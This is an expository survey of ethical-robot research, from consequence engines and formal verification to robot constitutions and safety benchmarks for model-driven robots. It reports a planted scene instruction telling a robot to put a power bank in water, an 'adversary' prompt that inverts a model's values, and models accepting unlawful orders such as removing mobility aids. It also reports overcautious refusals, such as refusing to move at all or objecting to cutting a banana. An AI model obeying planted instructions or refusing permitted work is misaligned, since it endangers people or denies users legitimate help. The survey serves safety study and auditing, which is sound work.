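The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can work without the engine. According to an explanation on the robotics site Robohub, the engine determines only what the robot must not do. It can still make the robot carry out a rescue, because the controller offers every possible movement and the engine can rule out all but the one that leads to the rescue.

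Suppose there is a hole ahead of the robot, and a person to one side is about to walk into it. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
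| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

The logic has two branches:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, allow only the action or actions that are least unsafe for the human.

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second branch applies and the robot goes ahead right, although two other actions would have left it unharmed. If the human were too far away to reach, her score would be 10 in every row, so the first branch would apply and the robot would keep itself safe.

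The rule has a gap. Suppose the human is safely away from the hole, but the robot would bump into her if it went "ahead right". Her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they differ, the second branch allows the three actions that score 0 for her, including "ahead", which drops the robot into the hole. To close the gap, the logic must include another step that compares the remaining actions by the danger to the robot.

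### Rescuing one "human", and failing to rescue two

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. The hole was a virtual square with sides of 60 centimetres. Robot A, named after Asimov, had a consequence engine and could detect the hole. Robot H stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

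An overhead tracking system supplied Robot A with everyone's position, and an external laptop ran the simulations and sent it the results over Wi-Fi. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half-second between updates. That was enough to simulate the next 10 seconds for each of 30 possible actions, each a move to a different point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

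To handle 30 actions, the team replaced the if-then logic with a formula that scored points higher the closer they were to A's goal. When the simulation showed H in danger, a second, stronger term raised the scores of points near H.

A always steered around the hole when it was alone in the arena. With one "human" present, A left its course every time, drove at H until H's obstacle avoidance made H turn away, and then continued to its goal. The paper does not state how many of these runs there were. The success depended on H swerving as programmed, whereas a distracted person might trip over an e-puck.

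The team then added a second "human", H2. Both "humans" started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. With so few runs, the true rate of saving at least one could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 73%.

A failed through indecision when both "humans" were in equal danger. The scores favoured neither, so it tried to reach both until it was too late for either. Winfield (2014) describes one such run on his blog as having "really great dithering". A succeeded when noise led the engine to detect danger to one "human" before the other. This sometimes happened because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and the engine updated only twice a second. A then went to the first "human" and,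 if there was time left, rescued the other as well.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2. They decided not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not an engineer's convenience. That is a respectable reason, but without a rule, A saved at least one "human" only 58% of the time. It would probably have done so far more often by picking one at random and ignoring the other, since it rescued a lone "human" every time.

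### Verifying the engine's choices

Thirty-three runs cover only a few of the situations a robot could meet. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore used a model checker in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). The checker could not handle the original program, so they wrote a new version of the engine in a small language of their own.

Their version filters the actions by an order of priority. Let *S*ₕ(*a*) be the total severity of the predicted outcomes of action *a* for humans, and *S*ᵣ(*a*) the total for the robot. The engine proceeds as follows:

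1. From all the available actions, keep those with the lowest *S*ₕ.
2. From these, keep those with the lowest *S*ᵣ.
3. The controller picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the original example, step 1 leaves only "ahead right". When the human stands safely to one side, step 1 leaves "ahead left", "ahead" and "stand still", and step 2 then removes "ahead". This version therefore closes the gap in the if-then logic.

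When several people are at risk, adding up severities can lead a robot to allow one severe harm to avoid several lesser ones. Dennis and colleagues sum the outcomes so that the robot harms as few people as possible. With the example scores, three collisions add up to 12 and one fall into the hole to 10, so the robot would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. An engineer could prevent this by giving the fall a much higher score, or by comparing the numbers of falls before considering collisions.

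The team tested the new engine in a simulated world of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two "humans" started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, while each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the "humans" never fell, because they sometimes fell when the hole lay between them and the robot. The robot moved in straight lines, so it could not reach them without falling in itself. Dennis and colleagues proved a narrower property for each "human": if the robot registers that this "human" is in danger and that there is a safe path to it, the "human" never falls.

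They had not expected this property to hold for both "humans", because the robot should have had to abandon one if both moved towards the hole together. But whenever that happened, the hole lay between the robot and the second "human", so the robot had no safe path and the property did not require it to act. The proof could succeed because the difficult case, in which the robot has a safe path to both "humans" but can save only one, never arose in the model.

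Using another tool, which calculates probabilities, the team found that the first "human" never fell and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23/32. Since the first was always safe, both survived in the remaining 28% of cases. The physical robots had done quite differently:

| | E-puck robots, 33 runs | 5 by 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "human" saved | about 58% | 100% |
| Both saved | 9% | about 28% |

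On the grid, the robot could cross any distance in one step, so hesitating did not stop it from reaching a human in time. The physical robot needed several seconds to reach anyone. The "humans" also behaved differently. On the grid they moved or waited at random, while the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole and differed only through small variations in their starts.

The figure of 0.71875 also depends on a detail unrelated to ethics, the robot's choice of first move. It always moved first to the same far corner, which was the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second "human". Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The e-puck team had refused to write a rule for deciding whom to save, but on the grid the distance calculation made the robot always favour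 the same "human".

The team also checked the engine by itself to remove the influence of the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let the checker assign each one any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. This gives 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ (65,536) for all four. In every case, if the engine allowed an action that sent the human into the hole, all the other actions would have too.

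The proof is a strong result, but it covers only a small part of the robot. It shows that the engine ranks predicted outcomes in the intended order, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Because the team had rewritten the engine, the proof does not cover the program that ran on the e-pucks.

### Moving to humanoid robots

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built the next version on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One NAO had an *ethical layer*, a consequence engine that checks the actions its ordinary controller proposes, and another stood in for the human. The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous.

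The layer compared at most five options instead of 30. These were the two tables and three points on the path the "human" seemed to be following, which the robot inferred from where the "human" was looking. A short list keeps the robot responsive, and Vanderelst and Winfield cite evidence that people, too, consider only two or three strategies at once.

The layer turned the distance *d* between a robot's predicted final position and the danger, in metres, into a safety level between 0 and 1:

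*I* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety level of about 0.08 at the dangerous table and about 0.92 half a metre away. If an option gave the "human" a level of 0.75 or lower, meaning it would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the option's score depended only on the safety of the "human". Otherwise, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was obeying an order.

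The robot was meant to follow Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey them second and protect itself third. In four experiments, it avoided the dangerous table when left alone, walked to it when ordered to, and intercepted the "human" on the way to danger, even when it had orders to go elsewhere. It carried out those orders after the rescue. The robot had a large advantage because it walked at about 8 centimetres a second and the "human" at about 3.

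Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws as a convenient test and do not recommend them as a code of ethics. The second experiment shows that anyone able to give the robot an order could send it to its destruction, which is one reason for caution.

### Replacing the score with explicit rules

A single score is hard to inspect. If one option gets 0.61 and another 0.58, an auditor cannot tell from those numbers whether the difference comes from the human's safety or the robot's. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulation but replaced the score with rules. Their robot compares options two at a time, in this order:

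1. Which option keeps the human further from danger?
2. If the human has given an order, which option comes closer to carrying it out?
3. Which option keeps the robot further from danger?
4. Which option is more likely to work in practice?

The robot moves to the next question only if both options are good enough on the current one, or equally good. An option is good enough if it meets a threshold, which most of the experiments set at 1.5 metres from the danger. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, because they determine when it may break a law. For example, a high threshold for danger to the robot makes it more likely to protect itself.

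They also added a *planner*. The e-puck controller had proposed every point on a grid, which would be impractical in a larger or busier place. The new layer first checks the tasks that the controller proposes. The planner adds up to three points where the robot could intercept the human, but only if all of those tasks leave her in danger.

In one experiment, the "human" was walking towards a dangerous object while the robot was heading for a safe one. The planner added three interception points, making five options. Going to either object, or to the interception point nearest the danger, would have let the "human" get too close to the dangerous object, so the robot eliminated all three at the first question. Nobody had given an order, so the robot chose whichever of the two remaining points was further from the danger.

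The rules for the fourth question improved the rescue. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers the point where it would wait longest for her, which allows for errors in the predicted walking times. Without this rule, the robot had arrived late and approached the "human" from the side. After the rule was added and the safety distances were reduced to suit the arena, the robot was already standing in the path when the "human" arrived.

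Each published result comes from a single run, which the team considers representative of several. The robot logged the options, their measurements and the rule it applied, so an investigator could reconstruct its choice.

Bremner and colleagues then verified the decision rules. They had learned from the earlier study how hard it is to extract a faithful model from an ordinary robot program, so this time they used software to translate the robot's own rules for the model checker. They proved each of the three laws in less than a minute with two options, but gave up after a week with three.

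To make the problem smaller for the model checker, they assumed that if the first option is safer than the second, and the second is safer than the third, then the first is safer than the third. The proofs then took between 64 and 76 hours each and covered about 1.7 million states. The assumption is reasonable for distances. The robot compared five options in the rescue, but the team argues that checking three is sufficient. The result probably extends to five because every comparison is between two options, though the model checker did not establish that.

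Bremner and colleagues describe the result as the first formally verified ethical robot, in a simple laboratory test. They claim that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has. Showing that it always does the right thing would require an accurate model of the world, and they do not claim to have done so.

### Turning the robot against its user

Two of the engine's builders, Vanderelst and Winfield, raise the most awkward objection to it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they show that an ethical robot is easy to make harmful.

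They again used two NAO robots, this time in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The "human" had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which one brought a reward. The robot knew which one did, and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted that the "human" would go wherever it pointed.

Let *q*ₕ be the desirability of a predicted outcome for the "human" and *q*ᵣ its desirability for the robot. Both are close to 0 for someone who ends up at the wrong button and close to 1 for someone who ends up far from it. The robot carries out the action with the highest total score, *q*. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculates *q*:

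| Version | Score | "Human" heads for the correct button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*ₕ | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*ᵣ | Takes the correct button and blocks the "human" | Takes the correct button and lets the "human" lose |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive version differs from the ethical one by a minus sign. It gains nothing by its behaviour and never takes the reward itself.

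Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is not surprising, because a robot needs the same knowledge of people to help them as to hurt them. They are more concerned about who might make the change. A manufacturer could build in a subtler version to exploit naive customers, and fear of exposure would be the main deterrent. A user or technician could choose bad settings, so they advise against letting people adjust a robot's ethics. Hackers could attack a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server would help, but would not stop an attacker who had stolen the keys.

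They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They concede that hackers can attack any car, but argue that explicit ethics makes the attacker's job easier because a few rules then control the car's behaviour.

In the experiment, the minus sign was dangerous because the robot could predict what the "human" would do. Removing the ethical layer from a driverless car would leave that ability in place, because the car has to predict what pedestrians will do anyway. Keeping the rules together in one small component also lets an auditor check whether it has changed. Running the model checker again on the modified program would reveal the reversed priority at once, but this helps only if somebody confirms that the program in the robot is the one the checker approved.

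### Whether anyone should build artificial moral agents

Other critics question the purpose of building such robots. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons researchers give for building "artificial moral agents", by which they mean robots that reason morally about a situation without real-time human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They find all of these reasons inadequate and argue that commercial development should stop until someone supplies better reasons.

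One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are entering places such as hospitals, where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, while the operator still decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs good training but doesn't need to be able to reason about ethics.

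Another reason given for building moral robots is to prevent harm. They point out that lawnmowers and lift doors can also injure people, and that engineers responded by adding guards and sensors or by restricting where people use the machines. A robot that only prevents injuries is merely safe, and calling it "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They also reject the argument that complex robots need morals because their behaviour is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but it does no harm because it can only play Go.

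These arguments fit the consequence engine fairly well, because its scores for falls and collisions measure only safety. Winfield wrote in 2014 that he did not claim his robot was ethical in a formal sense.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies from eight researchers, whose views differ considerably. Susan and Michael Anderson, who pioneered machine ethics, consider autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically to be inevitable, and say such machines will need some ethics. They would keep a human in charge where people disagree about what is right, and would blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour.

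Fabio Fossa argues that if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, handing the job to an autonomous machine hands over the judgement as well. Ben Byford adds that people are sometimes too slow to decide. Corti's operator has time to consider a warning, but a passenger in a driverless car may have stopped paying attention, so it could be safer never to return control at short notice.

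Adam Poulsen would limit moral reasoning to situations where it makes sensible use of a person's values. A care robot could adapt to how much company someone wants, within limits fixed in advance. A surgical robot should just be safe, because an ethical decision during an operation could injure the patient.

Winfield defends research into whether a computer can, in principle, model moral behaviour, and what machinery that would take. He remains sceptical about using ethical robots in the real world, so he concedes much of what the critics ask for, since their main demand concerns commercial robots.

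Byford's point seems the most useful to an engineer, because it replaces a general dispute with the question of whether a person could make a particular robot's decision in time. If so, the robot can raise an alarm and wait. If not, the designers have to settle the response in advance, and testing it matters more than whether they call it moral.

### What the engine cannot foresee

Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless action leads to a position where every further action is harmful. For example, a robot might enter a narrow corridor to let someone pass and then meet a wheelchair coming from the other end.

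Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With 30 actions, there are 900 sequences of two. At 20 seconds each, these amount to 18,000 seconds of simulated movement, which the e-puck's simulator would have needed 30 seconds to run instead of half a second. A robot that compares only five options has 25 sequences to simulate, but it may miss the one that works. Faster computers help, but each further step multiplies the number of sequences again.

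The engine also depends entirely on its simulator. The e-puck's simulator predicted that the "human" would continue in a straight line, and frequent updates corrected the small errors. The simulator in Bremner's robot relied on the assumptions that people always walk to an object and never know which objects are dangerous, so the robot would block an electrician on her way to repair a live cable.

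Better models of people exist for narrow tasks. Vanderelst and Winfield mention RIBA, a Japanese nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her. They argue that the model need only be as complex as the robot and its job require. This is encouraging for physical comfort, but a simulation of movement would not predict that a child will come to believe her toy loves her. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to people's autonomy, or to privacy within a family.

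Sometimes the robot would do better to ask than to predict. Dennis and Fisher give the example of someone who smokes at home. A support robot could check that she knows the dangers and, if she does, leave her alone. The laboratory robots could not do this, because their rules put preventing harm above everything else.

This fixed order of priorities is another limitation. Dennis and colleagues explain that their engine cannot make an exception when the harm to the robot is severe and the harm to the human is trivial. It would let the robot be destroyed rather than come slightly too close to someone. It also cannot treat the same outcome differently in different circumstances.

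Other systems are more flexible. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, an unmanned aircraft program whose order of priorities depends on the situation, and GenEth, which derives its priorities from professional ethicists' judgements on particular cases. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain that fixing the rules in advance is attractive because engineers can verify the system before anyone uses it. But the engineers must then settle on one interpretation of a word such as "harm", whose meaning varies with the context.

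Work on SLEEC rules in 2025 and 2026 has loosened the fixed order by giving each rule its own exceptions. But the enforcement system De Sanctis and colleagues published in 2026 only evaluates current conditions from its sensors. It does not simulate anything, so it does not solve the problems of looking ahead or modelling people.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by writing rules that are triggered by predictions. For example, the robot could be required to warn the user when its simulation shows her reaching the stairs within ten seconds, unless she has said she is going downstairs. A model checker could examine this rule like any other, but engineers would need trials with people to measure how often the prediction is right.

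Even a good predictor could give too many false warnings. Suppose one in 1,000 approaches to the stairs would end in a fall, and the robot recognises 99% of those but also gives a false warning in 5% of the harmless ones. It would then give about 50 false warnings for every correct one. A user who hears that many may well switch the robot off, so the designers would need to limit false warnings as well as missed falls.

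## Setting and testing rules for robots run by large AI models

The e-puck's consequence engine could compare 30 actions because its designers had listed them. Robots that run on large AI models have no such list. Users give them goals in ordinary language, such as "clean up this room", and neural networks trained on text, images and recordings of robots work out the steps and the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 divides this work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that the first, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people and plans the steps. Gemini Robotics ER 2 passes each step to a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which converts camera images and words into motor commands.

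Engineers cannot verify such a robot the way they would verify ALMI. No programmer wrote the instructions that move its arm, so nobody can draw a diagram of its states for a model checker to search. Much of the danger also depends on which objects the robot handles and what it does with them. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot arm can avoid every collision and still put an electronic device in water.

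*Semantic safety* means avoiding harms of this kind, such as serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Because these harms are too numerous to list, some developers write a set of general rules in English, called a *robot constitution*, and rely on a model to apply them. The developer can put the constitution in the planning model's prompt or have a second model use it to screen the plans.

### AutoRT's handwritten constitution

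An early example comes from Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*. Over seven months, their 53 robots made 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings to collect training data. One model described what a robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks. The language model then received a second prompt asking it to reject unsuitable ones. Both prompts contained the constitution, which had three main parts:

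- **Foundational rules.** A robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders, in that order of priority.
- **Safety rules.** It must not attempt tasks involving living things, or handle sharp or electrical objects.
- **Embodiment rules.** It must not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt tasks that need two arms.

Ahn and colleagues based their foundational rules on Asimov's laws, with two changes. They dropped the rule against allowing harm through inaction, because their robots could do so little. They also put self-protection above obedience, because people were likely to request tasks that would damage the robots.

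In 64 ordinary scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsafe or impossible. The screening step rejected 17 of the 31, and human operators refused the other 14 when those reached them. Screening also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The team also set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, 18% of the tasks proposed for these scenes were safe and feasible. With the constitution in both prompts, 83% of the tasks that passed screening were safe and feasible.

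The constitution helped a great deal, but one task in six was still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt cannot guarantee obedience. Their robots stopped if the force on a joint grew too high, and each had an emergency stop button. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, and someone kept the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded them.

### Generating rules and testing them

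Handwritten rules cover only what their writers think of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write the rules instead:

1. Start with a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it.
3. The model invents contexts and instructions for the new scene. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler.
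4. It writes rules against the undesirable actions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
5. A merging step goes through thousands of these rules. It adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
6. An amending step looks for a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule and repeats. Asimov's first law would forbid a robot surgeon to operate, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

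People are supposed to review the generated rules. One rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Most offices would delete it, but Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a healthcare facility might want it.

The same process produced questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on injury reports from American hospitals and on ethical dilemmas. A typical question describes a situation and asks whether an instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with human judgements, so random guessing would score about 50%.

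The team tested each constitution twice. In the "adversary" test, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. This was meant to show how much of the good behaviour came from the written rules. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
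| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the difference between 58.6% and the best average, 84.3%, comes from the adversary test. In normal use, the best constitution added only about four percentage points, and the 32 unamended rules made the model worse. The adversary comparison is also uneven. With a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction broke the rules, but without one it had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is the judgement it had just been ordered to reverse. The 84.3% is also the highest score among 339 constitutions tested on the same questions, so it is probably slightly too high.

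The winning constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. An auditor could read it but would struggle to find its contradictions. Another generated constitution, inspired by science fiction, averaged 81.7% with only about 17,000 characters, which seems a much better trade-off between score and length.

Some mistakes came from applying a sensible rule too literally. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its constitution included a rule protecting fragile items.

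### Results from late 2025 and 2026

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos and the physical limits of particular robots. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They did worse on video, where accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

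In the hardest part, models were given a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and had to point to the objects in a picture that they could safely handle. They pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would presumably make this mistake less often. Training on just 200 examples lowered the violation rate of one of Google's robot models below that of any other model tested.

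A further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether the planning model, which supervises the model that moves the robot, refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The model also followed safety instructions and detected people better than its predecessor and other leading models.

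Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including in healthcare. A company using this model for the robot that reminds people to take their tablets would have to explain why this use was not safety-critical.

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, makes a robot arm carry out its decisions, in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. It covers five kinds of risk:

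| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water |
| Unsafe plan | A laptop lies between a cup and the coaster where it should go |
| Sudden event | A cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put there |
| Planted instruction | A note in the scene tells the robot to put a power bank in water |
| Forgotten fact | The user asks for a pan that has been on the heat |

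Three of the six models came from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), and the others were Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The benchmark includes potential harm, so the milk case counts even if nothing spilled. The highest rate matches 10 harmful runs in 13, so it probably comes from the few physical tasks and is imprecise. The tasks are also deliberately dangerous. Even so, a model can pass a written safety test and still act dangerously when it controls an arm.

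With the physical robot, some models instead became so cautious around people that they struggled with tasks they had completed smoothly in simulation.

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested much simpler rules. One limited a humanoid to 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within a metre, and another stopped it at half a metre. Four small or older models each received scripted commands and invented sensor readings in sessions of 100 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini did so up to 13 times in a session. When the rules allowed slow movement, only Gemini consistently slowed the robot down, while the other models sometimes refused to move it at all.

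They also shortened the conversation history given to the models, a common way to save money, and kept the safety rules in the prompt. The three commercial models made fewer mistakes overall, but GPT-4o-mini's serious violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. An auditor therefore needs to test the whole configuration, because a routine cost-saving change can alter how well the model follows its rules.

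*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that no benchmark yet measures the full time a real robot takes to respond after a danger appears. This time matters because a robot can correctly decide to stop but do so too late to prevent a collision. *ARC* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A hospital would need its own tests, for instance with drip stands and patients who cannot move out of the way.

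### Discrimination and unlawful instructions

Most of these benchmarks concern physical harm. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Hundt and colleagues, examined how language models in robot roles treat different people and whether they accept unlawful orders.

The discrimination tests used decisions a social robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, and whom to help in a rescue or at home. The prompts varied the person's described traits, including race, disability, nationality and religion. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In the safety tests, the researchers gave the models dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions in ordinary language. The models accepted some of these, including instructions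 to take away people's mobility aids.

The models are now old and no robot carried out the orders, so the results do not show how often a current robot would behave this way. The method is still useful to an auditor, who can change one word in a person's description and compare the model's answers without access to its internals.

Hundt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. A fault like that would defeat even a well-written rule about keeping away from people. Auditors should therefore measure how reliably a robot detects people from different groups, as well as what it does after detecting them.

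### One instruction under two kinds of rule

In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot that is cooking is told to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove still on. Gemini 1.5 Pro received a picture of the scene, the instruction and a constitution of 384 rules. It classified the instruction as a violation, cited a rule about addressing hazards such as fire, and proposed turning off the stove first.

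A formal SLEEC rule for the same case might be: when the robot is about to leave the kitchen and a burner is on, then it turns the burner off first, unless an adult is in the kitchen. The two approaches would handle some variations differently. Only the model's answer in the first row is a published result.

| Situation | Constitution | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| A burner is on and the kitchen is empty | The model proposes turning it off | The robot turns it off |
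| The stove is off, but a candle is burning beside a curtain | The fire rule applies if the model detects the candle | No rule applies, so the robot leaves |
| A burner is on and an adult is asleep at the table | The model must judge whether the stove is unattended | The exception applies, so the robot leaves |
| Soup has to simmer for three hours | The model may allow it or object | The robot turns the burner off and spoils the soup |

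The constitution handles the candle better because "hazard" covers things its writers never considered. The formal rule does badly in three of the four rows, but its failures are predictable. Anyone who reads it can work out what the robot will do about the sleeping adult and change the exception before a fire starts.

An auditor could establish much more about the formal rule. Suppose another rule tells the robot to go to its user immediately if she falls in the bedroom. If she falls while a burner is on, the robot cannot obey both rules, and checking software would report the conflict. Once the team resolved the conflict, a model checker could show that the control program follows the rules in every run the model allows. The auditor would still have to test whether the robot detects burners and adults correctly.

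Under a constitution, the AI model would resolve the same conflict by itself, perhaps sensibly, but nobody would know how until a test included that conflict. The auditor could confirm which text was in the prompt and measure the error rate on a large set of kitchen scenes. Even if the model is right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 such decisions is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming its errors are independent. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after every update to the model.

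The model cited a relevant rule when explaining its decision about the stove, which helps a reviewer see where to disagree. But it generated that citation as part of its answer, so the citation does not prove that the rule caused the decision.

Bajrami and colleagues sensibly suggest that an ordinary program should enforce a rule if software can check both its trigger and its response from measured quantities, as with a speed limit near people. That leaves the language model with rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as not handing over a tool blade-first. They add that a model that cannot reliably respect a numerical limit should not be given these harder rules either.

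### Limiting a learned controller with a separate checker

In a hybrid robot, a learned model proposes actions and something else can block them. How much an auditor can conclude depends on what does the blocking.

LEASH, the safety system that Zhu and colleagues propose, uses another AI model to check the robot's task before planning starts, each proposed action, and any step that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each time, the checking model uses the current camera images to give a safety score, and the robot may continue only if the score exceeds a threshold. The checks reduced harm for all six planning models, four of which caused none in the physical tests.

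Zhu and colleagues first tried GPT-6 Luna as the checker, but each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more checks. They switched to a faster type of model that outputs only a score or a choice. The planner and the checker read the same written policy, which keeps the planner from wasting time on plans the checker will reject. But if the policy omits a hazard, both lack a rule for it. The checker is also a learned model, so the auditor still gets an error rate rather than a proof. Thirteen physical tasks are far too few to show that this rate is low.

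Other hybrids use a mathematical checker. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), AI models plan for two mobile robots, but every movement command has to pass a *reachability* check, which calculates where a robot could end up and whether it could hit something on the way. The AI models cannot overrule this check, so an auditor has one small component to verify, however unpredictable the planner is. The paper warns that its precautions are not a safety certification. The check also would not stop a robot from giving peanuts to the wrong person.

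Rules written in English can also be translated into formal logic before the robot plans. Bajrami and colleagues describe SELP, which does this for safety constraints and then prevents the language model from producing a plan that breaks them. In simulated drone flights, 95.2% of its plans were safe, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 without constraints. An auditor would also have to check the translation, because SELP could perfectly enforce a formula that misstates the original rule.

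These checks have drawbacks. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that correcting a two-armed robot's movements to avoid collisions gives guarantees but adds delay. The alternative is to train the robot to avoid collisions, but what it learns may fail in an unfamiliar arrangement.

A check may also enforce less than it appears to. The robot in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) must take a fresh look at the scene before it declares a task finished. The program enforces the look, but the AI model still judges whether the task is done. For the stove, a similar program could keep the robot in the kitchen until it had read the burner sensor and found every burner off. This would guarantee only the sensor reading, and the model would still decide what to do about the candle by the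 curtain.

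## Specifying and assessing transparency

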